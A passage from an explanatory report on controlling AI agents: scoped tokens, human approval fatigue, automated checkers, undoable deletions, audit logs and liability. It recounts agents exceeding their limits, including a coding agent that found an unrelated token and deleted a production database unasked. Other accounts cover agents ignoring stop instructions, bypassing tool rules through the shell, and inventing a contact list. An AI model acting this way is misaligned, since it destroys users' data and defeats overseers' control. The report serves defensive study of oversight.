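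In the supplier case, the first token could allow the agent to read suppliers and orders for ten minutes. The agent would then list the duplicates and request a second token to archive only those records. Nobody would have to guess the record numbers in advance, and there would be a pause between the agent's decision and its first change to the accounts.

Companies can also limit some permissions more tightly than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues for treating low-stakes and high-stakes work differently. A company might let agents read most supplier and order data without a new request, which would solve the problem of the missing purchase history, and reserve narrow, short-lived grants for archiving and payments. This would increase the risk of leaks, because an agent that can read more data can also send more of it to an outside firm.

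The reply is persuasive as a design, but Zhou and Zhang present staged access as a direction for research and do not measure how often it would interrupt people or how many errors it would catch. Someone or something also has to decide whether each request for more access fits the task. Some systems let a language model choose the scopes, but it can misread the task as the agent can. Others ask the user, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

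In the supplier case, the detail in the second request would matter as much as the permission. A request to "archive duplicate suppliers" would give the analyst nothing to check, but a list with the date of each supplier's last order could have revealed the 40 pairs in which the company was still buying from both.

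## Whether permissions and human approval hold in practice

A list like that helps only if the analyst reads it. Giving an agent a narrow token also doesn't contain it if it can find a broader one. In April 2026, a coding agent found a broader token and used it to delete a database that a small software company's customers relied on.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

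The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, so the agent looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says the company didn't know the token could also delete volumes.

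The agent then sent Railway a single command containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. It erased the live production database stored on the volume, along with its backups.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The reply is weak evidence of the cause because a model composes such explanations afterwards, but a wrong guess about staging would fit the events.

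On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive recovered the data from separate disaster backups on Sunday evening. In Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remained, but this may refer to the older backup that Crane restored first. The Deep Dive also says neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly.

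| Step | What could have stopped the agent | What PocketOS had |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets the mismatch and plans a deletion | A rule that the software enforces | Written rules, which the agent broke |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | A block on reading that file, or no token on the disk | No block that Crane mentions |
| It uses the token on the production volume | A token without access to production volumes | A token for the whole account |
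| It sends the command | A person's approval, or a confirmation step at Railway | No confirmation step at Railway |
| Railway deletes the volume | A delay before the deletion becomes permanent | A 48-hour delay on Railway's website, but not for commands from programs |
| The backups disappear | Separate backups that the customer can reach | Separate backups that only Railway could reach |

The written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But a model can fail to follow an instruction, and nothing else enforced this one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts a similar case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and didn't stop when told to.

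Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the set-up page didn't make this choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But those limits control where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no way to restrict an ordinary token to domain settings. If the domains belonged to the production system, even the narrowest token that could manage them might have been able to delete the volume. Crane's complaint is therefore partly justified even if Railway's description is correct.

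Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. A reviewer would have seen `volumeDelete` and an ID beginning `3d2c42fb`, but nothing showing that the volume was in production. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This would have interrupted the deletion, but the message would have been of little use unless it named the production database.

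The delay looks like the most dependable control in the table, because it would have worked without anyone predicting what the agent would do. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

### Too much permission, or the wrong use of it

At PocketOS, the main permission problem was that a token for managing web domains could also delete a database. In other incidents, such as the supplier case, the agent misused a permission that its job plausibly required.

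Anthropic has had incidents of this second kind among its own staff. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The company's incident log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to a model taking more initiative than the user intended.

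An older case shows that a temporary instruction may not stop an agent. Danilchenko reports in *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* that in July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells an AI coding service, destroyed a software founder's database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's ability to change the database.

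Narrowing an agent's permissions works well when it has more access than it needs, but helps less when it misuses access it does need. An engineer who wants help deleting branches has to let the agent delete some. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission for one route to a goal need not cover another, but a token that allows both routes can't restrict the agent to the one the user intended.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let them. Some reports had more than one cause. The model took an action that didn't match the user's intention in 130 of them, and failed to follow explicit instructions in 56. Malicious instructions planted in content that the agent read contributed to 21. Such instructions can exploit properly granted permissions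 as well as excessive ones. Because people choose which problems to report, the counts don't show how often agents cause damage, but they suggest that attackers cause only a small part of the problems users report.

### Getting round a limit

Many of the limits on coding agents are built into the agents' own software, and these often failed in the incidents that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not the shell. If the software blocked the agent from opening a file, the agent could still print the file's contents with a typed command. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's wording but not its effect. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, won't stop a Python script that deletes the same files.

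Sandboxes, which confine a program to part of a machine, were a factor in 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, so users turned them off, and others left valuable files where the agent could access them. Strict rules can also lead users to turn protections off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

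This evidence counts mainly against limits that depend on recognising a dangerous command. A limit in the system that holds the data is much harder to get round. If Railway had refused to let the domain token delete volumes, rewording the command wouldn't have helped the agent. The agent could still have looked for another token, so permissions contain an agent only if they cover every credential it can reach.

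### How often people say yes

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August. Users don't accept everything, since they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, rather than because they think it is unsafe.

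A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will accept 97 per cent.

Experience makes people more willing to stop reviewing each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* also reports these figures. The Anthropic study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often too, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to move from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That can be a sensible way to supervise an agent that edits files under version control, but a person would step in too late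 to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

Programmers vary in how carefully they say they check permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

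### What reviewers miss

To test whether people catch bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing too many. But most testers missed the command even early on. Some of that may be *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. The experiment can't distinguish this from indifference, because the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where a bad command wouldn't harm them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show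 that manual approval works badly, because it was replacing manual approval with a product feature.

Participants in Yan's independent experiment showed better judgement, though hardly enough to rely on. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40 per cent of the time.

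One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Almost everyone allowed it, and many users might welcome it. Excluding that call, the share falls to about 32 per cent. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the recipient, the data or the amount of money. Most approval requests in real products show only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This difference could explain part of the gap between the two experiments, although the people and tasks also differed.

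A clearer description still won't help if the important fact is somewhere else. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that agents create this new problem, in addition to the familiar one of people ignoring warnings. For example, the orders that show it would be a mistake to delete supplier 2217 are in the purchase history, not in the deletion request.

### The cost of 120 requests a day

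Suppose an employee's agents ask for approval 120 times a day. Spending 15 seconds on each request would take the employee 30 minutes, not counting the time needed to return to interrupted work. Spending five seconds on each would take ten minutes, but at 240 words a minute, the employee could read only 20 words of each request instead of 60. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action, which would come to 16 minutes a day.

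None of these speeds allows time to investigate. If looking up a pair of suppliers in the purchase history took two minutes, checking the 40 wrong pairs alone would take 80 minutes, and the analyst wouldn't know in advance which pairs were wrong.

If the employee caught dangerous requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, and one arrived each working day, the employee would stop about one every seven days. Someone protecting their own work may catch many more. Even so, 120 logged approvals don't prove oversight, because an employee can click to approve a request without checking it.

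### Asking about fewer things

Defenders of human approval reply that the problem is the number of requests, and that software should request approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, requesting approval for more actions can make a system less safe, because each extra request leaves the reviewer with less attention for the others.

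Suppose, for example, that four of the 120 daily requests are dangerous and a tired employee catches one in ten of the dangerous ones. That prevents an average of 0.4 dangerous actions a day. If software passed only 12 requests to the employee, including three of the dangerous ones, and the employee caught half of those three, the average would rise to 1.5 a day. The improvement depends on the employee reading more carefully when there is less to read.

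The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives that assumption some support, as 76.6 per cent of respondents said they checked requests more carefully if the requests involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. But these answers are self-reported, and Yan's experiment suggests otherwise. A second group of participants saw only ten requests, because software had approved the rest, and allowed 46 per cent of the seven unwanted actions. A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of about 11 requests and allowed 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

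Participants in the third group could have written rules that blocked whole categories of action, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the requests. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this. Eighteen requests are too few to cause much fatigue, so cutting the number of requests might still help someone who would otherwise face 120, but the result suggests that this isn't enough by itself.

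Limits on spending and deletion work without anyone's attention, because the system blocks anything above the limit. But they have to measure the right thing. A cap on the number of deletions would have limited the loss of supplier records, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the whole database in one step. A hosting company would have to base its limit on the amount of data or on whether a live service was using it. The case for such limits rests mostly on arithmetic so far, since none of these experiments tested them.

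### Software that screens requests

Anthropic's *auto mode* replaces most approval requests in Claude Code with a check by another model. It became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. The agent can read files and edit inside the project without this check. For other actions, a fast first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reconsiders what was flagged. If the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

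The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so the agent couldn't persuade the checker to approve an action. The rules block an agent from searching for other credentials after a login error, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their review to the software's would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent. Testers who saw only a handful of requests might have done better, but the experiment didn't include such a group.

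The commands in that experiment were obviously dangerous. Anthropic's earlier test used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the checker missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

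The checker mistakenly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. At that rate, an employee whose agents made 120 such calls a day would see a mistaken block about every other day, which is far less trouble than answering 120 approval requests a day.

Evidence from real use is encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped an agent on Anthropic's own systems from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and deleting training jobs using hundreds of chips.

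Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, criticises this kind of automatic reviewer because users often have little or no control over it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

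Auto mode might have blocked the supplier deletions because they were a bulk, irreversible action that the analyst hadn't explicitly requested. It couldn't have identified the 40 wrong pairs, because it wouldn't have received the purchase history or the other firm's list. If the analyst had then confirmed that the agent could delete duplicates, auto mode probably wouldn't have blocked the deletions again.

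### Deletions that people can undo

Will Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the database tools are at fault when an agent wipes a database. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes such tools, but the argument has practical support, because people don't have to judge an action correctly beforehand if they can reverse it.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system based on this principle. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command so that the agent can see what changed and restore an earlier state. The agent still needs the user's permission to read sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

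The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks in which a command secretly did damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the change seemed to fit the goal, so the agent left it, but the user could still reject it before it became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as without the system, and needed fewer responses from users.

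This is the best direct evidence that a design can reduce both interruptions and permanent damage, but it comes from the system's developers and covers only files on one machine. The final review is also an approval, with the same risk that the user accepts everything. The three tasks in which the agent detected no problem resemble the supplier case, where the job seemed to require deleting the records.

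A delay before deletion can also confuse people. In August, a Railway customer's deleted volumes stayed visible during the 48-hour wait, so the customer, meirelon, kept repeating the deletions and reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that they weren't working. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the service has to show clearly that a deletion is pending.

The delay also has to last until someone notices the damage. In the file incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed, 83 per cent noticed immediately, as Crane did. The loss of the supplier records, however, might go unnoticed for weeks. By then a 48-hour delay would have run out, but archived records could still be restored.

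## Tracing an agent's action to a person

If nobody misses the deleted suppliers for weeks, the company will have to work out what happened from its records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this attribution and divides it into two parts. *Causal attribution* identifies the agent that caused the harm. *Principal attribution* identifies the person or organisation that authorised the agent. A company can manage one without the other. For example, it might establish which agent deleted the suppliers but not whose job the agent was doing, because several analysts share that agent.

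Many security specialists see tracing an agent's action to a person as a record-keeping problem. Reid and colleagues say that when one organisation controls all the agents, it can already use mature standards to link each agent to an accountable person. In *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), Jai Dargan, chief executive of the identity-security company Hydden, says that most enterprises can't identify who created an agent or who authorised its access. Dargan proposes keeping a continuous record that the agent can't edit.

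Others doubt that records are enough to trace an agent's action to a person, because they show the order of events but not who made the decision. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that even complete logs can't show what a person understood when approving an action.

### The same deletions in two sets of logs

In the supplier case, the agent used the analyst's own token, which is impersonation. The accounting system's audit log might contain 40 lines like these:

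```
14:06:12  user=analyst-17  action=delete  supplier=2217  result=ok
14:06:13  user=analyst-17  action=delete  supplier=2304  result=ok
```

The one-second gap suggests that a program sent the requests, but the log might look the same if the analyst had ticked 40 boxes and pressed "delete" once. Some logs also include a network address or a program's name, but neither reliably distinguishes an agent from a person.

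Suppose instead that the company had used delegation, that the agent's token allowed deletion, and that every system recorded the same task identifier. An investigator could then put together lines from four logs:

```
14:00:03  login server       task=T-581  user=analyst-17  agent=desktop-agent-4  allowed: read, delete
14:01:07  desktop-agent-4    task=T-581  sent supplier names and addresses to compare-agent-88
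14:04:55  compare-agent-88   task=T-581  returned pairs, including 2216 and 2217
14:06:12  accounting system  task=T-581  user=analyst-17  agent=desktop-agent-4  deleted 2217
```

The investigator could start from the missing supplier, search for T-581 and work backwards. The desktop agent deleted supplier 2217 on the analyst's behalf, after the cloud-hosted agent had paired 2217 with 2216. The analyst's name still appears beside the deletion, but now as the person the agent was working for.

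Without the task identifier, the investigator would have to match the logs by time, which is unreliable if the analyst runs two jobs at once. The identifier helps only if the accounting system stores it and the other firm both records it and agrees to share its log.

Even these lines don't show whether the analyst expected a merge to delete anything. The login server recorded permission to delete, but the analyst may have accepted a standard set of permissions without reading it.

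### What a usable record contains

To reconstruct a job like this, an investigator needs seven kinds of information:

| What to record | In the supplier case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct identity for each running agent | `desktop-agent-4`, not just "desktop agent" | Two copies running at once look the same |
| The instruction | The analyst's request, word for word | Nobody can tell whether the agent went beyond it |
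| The authority used | The permission to read and delete, and who gave it | Nobody can tell whether the agent had permission |
| Tool calls with their parameters | "Delete supplier 2217" | The log shows 40 deletions but not which records |
| Handovers | The names and addresses sent, and the list returned | The bad list seems to come from the desktop agent |
| Approvals | Who approved what, and when | A click could refer to anything |
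| Results | The accounting system's reply to each request | Failed attempts look like deletions |

Reid and colleagues also recommend recording both a message and what an agent inferred from it. In one of their examples, from mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it. A record of who had created the file, and from what source, would have distinguished it from a genuine list.

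Draft standards don't yet require all seven items. Zhao examines a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets its own minimum of seven fields for an audit record. These fields include the action an agent requested but not the parameters that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore record 40 deletions without the supplier numbers and still meet the minimum.

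Approvals need particular care. Zhao describes an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each outside recipient and attachment in advance, through the company's authorisation server. For one email, the logs of the agent, the server and the mail gateway all match. For a second email, sent to a press address, the agent's log shows a click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, sending that email broke the policy. The user may well have clicked "confirm", but only the agent's software recorded it.

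The policy lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. In the supplier case, the analyst could similarly approve the whole list of deletions through the login server, which would store a hash of the list. An investigator could then check whether the agent deleted only the records on that list.

### What organisations say they can trace

The most widely quoted figure on this subject is that 68 per cent of organisations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. It comes from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit that surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

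The detailed results are milder than the headline. The 68 per cent could not distinguish the two "very clearly", but presumably some of them could do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25 per cent agreed strongly.

Tracing is difficult partly because agents often use a person's account or a shared one. In the survey, 31 per cent of respondents said agents operated under a person's identity, and 43 per cent said agents used shared or generic service accounts. Only 36 per cent gave an agent its own identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so a company might have good records for some agents and poor records for others.

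Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention and controls for agents, surveyed 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI at large organisations in February 2026, with a marketing research company. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they could definitively prove an agent had caused a security or fraud incident. The question covered attackers' agents as well as those the organisations used themselves, so the result is an imperfect guide to cases like the deleted suppliers.

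Roughly a quarter to a third of organisations seem to feel sure of their records. In the two surveys, 32 per cent said they could tell agents from people "very clearly", 25 per cent strongly agreed that they could trace agents' actions, and 26 per cent gave the most confident answer about proof. Neither survey tested whether they were right. A better measure would be to give companies a staged incident and see how many could identify the agent and the person behind it.

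Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found more pessimism in another survey, in which 84 per cent of respondents doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access controls. Strata Identity, also an identity vendor, commissioned that survey.

### Logs kept by the party they describe

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that an ordinary log is good enough for finding a software fault but not for settling a dispute, because the party whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays it. That party has both a reason and the means to leave things out. If the desktop agent's log is a file on the laptop, it is also weak evidence because the agent, which runs with the analyst's access rights, may be able to edit it.

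Agents' records can also be incomplete by accident. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined records from SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, the software rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of tests lacked tool calls that the model had made. Those records contained nothing false and no sign that anything was missing.

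Of 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, only 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader couldn't have known which records to distrust. The researchers also examined 16 software frameworks for running agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for a record that can be checked. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records and gave readers either the original or the altered copy. The table shows how often each reader thought that someone had altered the record:

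| Reader | Altered copies | Unaltered originals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most changes, but it also wrongly flagged two in five originals as altered. The researchers had designed the changes to be hard to spot, so clumsier tampering might be easier to detect. Even so, finding the desktop agent's log convincing would have given an investigator little evidence that it was accurate.

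### Hash chains and outside copies

A *hash chain* makes later changes to a log detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, calculates the hash of each entry from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its contents:

H_n = SHA-256(H_(n−1), n, E_n)

SHA-256 is a standard function for producing hashes, *n* is the entry's number, and E_n is its contents. If someone changes entry 12 from "deleted 2217" to "archived 2217", the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If they also replace that hash, entry 13 fails the check, because its hash depends on entry 12's.

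Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from entry 12 onwards, and the altered chain would pass the check. The company can detect this by regularly sending the latest hash to another firm, or to storage that nobody can edit, because the rewritten chain would no longer match the stored hash. Entries written since the last copy could still be changed without detection. If the company sent a hash every midnight, for example, someone could alter the record of that afternoon's deletions until then.

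Signing the entries with a secret key helps show who wrote them, but an operator who controls both the log and the key can rewrite the entries and sign them again. Oswal and Cadeddu admit their system has this weakness. A customer who had exported an earlier copy could still detect the change.

None of this ensures that an entry was true when it was written. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, claims only to show that a record existed and hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't prove who wrote the record, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the contents are correct. A chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a similar design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the design can protect only the events that reach it.

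Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to Aider, a coding agent, and making Aider write false records. In 14 runs Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Checking the agent's record against a separate one worked much better. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger of what passed between the agent's software and the model, so comparing the two showed what the agent's record had left out or made up. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. The tests involved coding tasks in a controlled environment, so a company's results might be worse, but the advantage over careful reading is large.

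The accounting system already keeps a separate log of the supplier deletions. If a deletion appears there but not in the agent's log, the agent's log may be incomplete, or the analyst may have deleted that supplier personally. A deletion that appears only in the agent's log might never have happened.

Such comparisons can disprove a claim more easily than they can prove it. Suppose the company says that a person approved every deletion. Zhao's reasoning implies that one real deletion missing from a complete approval log would refute this. To prove the claim, the company would need a log that no deletion could bypass, and an approval for every entry in it. The accounting system's log comes close, because every ordinary deletion has to go through that system.

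### Which step was the mistake

Even with complete and accurate logs from every agent, the company has to decide which action caused the loss. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a counterfactual test, in which a step is a decisive error if correcting it and letting the job continue from there would have prevented the failure. It notes that several steps by different agents may meet this test.

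In the supplier case, at least two changes could have prevented the wrong deletions. If the cloud-hosted agent had left out the 40 bad pairs, the desktop agent wouldn't have deleted those records. If the desktop agent had checked the purchase history before deleting anything, it could have rejected the pairs. Researchers often choose the earliest decisive error, which would put the blame on the cloud-hosted agent. That rule is sensible for finding faults in software, but it doesn't settle who should have been more careful.

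Whether the cloud-hosted agent made an error depends on what it received. *CoLFA* (2026) points out that the inputs needed to judge one agent's step may be in other agents' records. The desktop agent sent only names and addresses. If two branches had the same name and nearly the same address, the cloud-hosted agent may have made a reasonable match with what it had, and the earlier mistake was that the desktop agent sent too little information.

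Longer logs can make it harder to find the step that caused a failure. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that repetitive and irrelevant entries make this difficult for language models.

Sometimes agents cause harm although no single step is wrong. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*, and say that investigators can attribute the harm only to the agents as a group. In one of their examples, several retailers' pricing agents separately learn that competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, although the agents never communicate. Each agent's log would contain ordinary price changes.

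An agent's explanation may not resolve these questions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Reid and colleagues warn that this text doesn't always match the strategy the model follows. They still consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. Investigators can check parts of it against other records. If the desktop agent wrote that two suppliers had the same tax number, its tool calls would show whether it had looked up those numbers. If it hadn't, the investigator would know that the agent had no basis for the reason it gave, but not what had led it to delete the record.

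The doubters are therefore right that a company can't learn from logs what the analyst or the model had in mind, but it often doesn't need to. With the delegation logs, the company could establish that the analyst asked for a merge, another firm's agent supplied the bad list, and the desktop agent acted on it without checking the purchase history. With the impersonation log, it would have only the analyst's name.

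### Personal data in full logs

A log detailed enough to explain the deletions would contain suppliers' names and addresses, perhaps their bank details, and whatever the analyst typed during the session. Keeping all of it for years creates the same privacy problems as any other monitoring, and puts the data in one place where a thief could steal it all at once.

Deleting old entries would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating its hashes from a digest (a fingerprint) of the sensitive contents rather than from the encrypted contents. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents but keeps the rest of the entry, so the chain still passes its check. The company could then prove that it had allowed an action at 14:06, but if the supplier's number was in the erased part, it could not show which record the agent had deleted.

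Zhao proposes that the separate record keep only the fields needed to check a particular claim. To check whether the analyst approved each deletion, the accounting system would need the time, the agent, the task, the approval and the supplier's number, but not the analyst's prompts. A company could keep these fields for several years and delete the full transcripts much sooner.

### Where another company's records begin

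The line from `compare-agent-88` is the hardest of the four to obtain, because another firm holds it. Reid and colleagues say each organisation can log its own agents, but investigators can't join the logs without shared infrastructure. They recommend a common system of agent identities, a shared log that makes tampering evident, and signed records from each participant. A signature commits the other firm to one account, so it can't easily produce a different one after a complaint, although the signature doesn't prove that the firm's agent did what the record describes.

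Existing connections between agents don't provide all this. In April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different organisations find each other and hand over tasks. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that these handovers carry real access rights but lack accountability structures that anyone can verify cryptographically. They regard every handover between agents as a possible accountability gap.

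On the open internet, a company may not know whose agent it is dealing with. Stojan reports that, in Arkose's analysis of the third quarter of 2026, 97.7 per cent of the agent sessions Arkose classed as legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but Reid and colleagues note that nobody does this for agents that people host themselves. Such an agent can cause trouble and then return under a different name.

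The company in the supplier case at least knows which firm ran the comparison. Its contract could require that firm to record the task identifier, sign its logs and keep them long enough to still be available if a supplier complains late. The contract would also have to cover any other company's agent that the firm used, or the records could stop where the firm handed work to that agent.

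## Who answers for what an agent does

A contract that secures the comparison firm's logs would help the company show what happened, but it wouldn't settle who pays for the losses. Suppose one of the 40 suppliers whose records were deleted was paid £12,000 two months late and had to borrow in the meantime, and the company spent £30,000 rebuilding the records.

Some people argue that the company should answer for this as the deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system to use), and that existing law already requires it to. Others would hold the analyst responsible for launching the agent, or make the developers share the cost. Some philosophers think part of the responsibility belongs to nobody, because no one both knew what the agent would do and had control over it.

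These views sometimes concern different things, because answering for harm can mean paying for it, accepting blame or explaining how it happened. The company may have to pay the supplier even if nobody who works there did anything wrong.

### The deployer answers for its staff and tools

The supplier's claim for the £12,000 is straightforward. The company agreed to pay for the goods and received them, and losing a record doesn't cancel the debt. A court could decide the claim without knowing that an agent was involved. Many disputes over agents' mistakes will probably be like this, because a company that breaks a contract is normally liable whether its staff, its contractors or its software caused the breach.

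Responsibility for harm outside a contract is harder to assign. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work and can spread the cost through prices and insurance.

An employer generally can't avoid liability by showing that the employee broke a rule. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, against the company's printed instructions. The company still had to pay for the damage because the driver was doing the job it employed him to do, even though he did it badly. By the same reasoning, a ban on unapproved agents might justify disciplining the analyst, but it would be a weak defence against a claim from an outsider the analyst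 had carelessly harmed.

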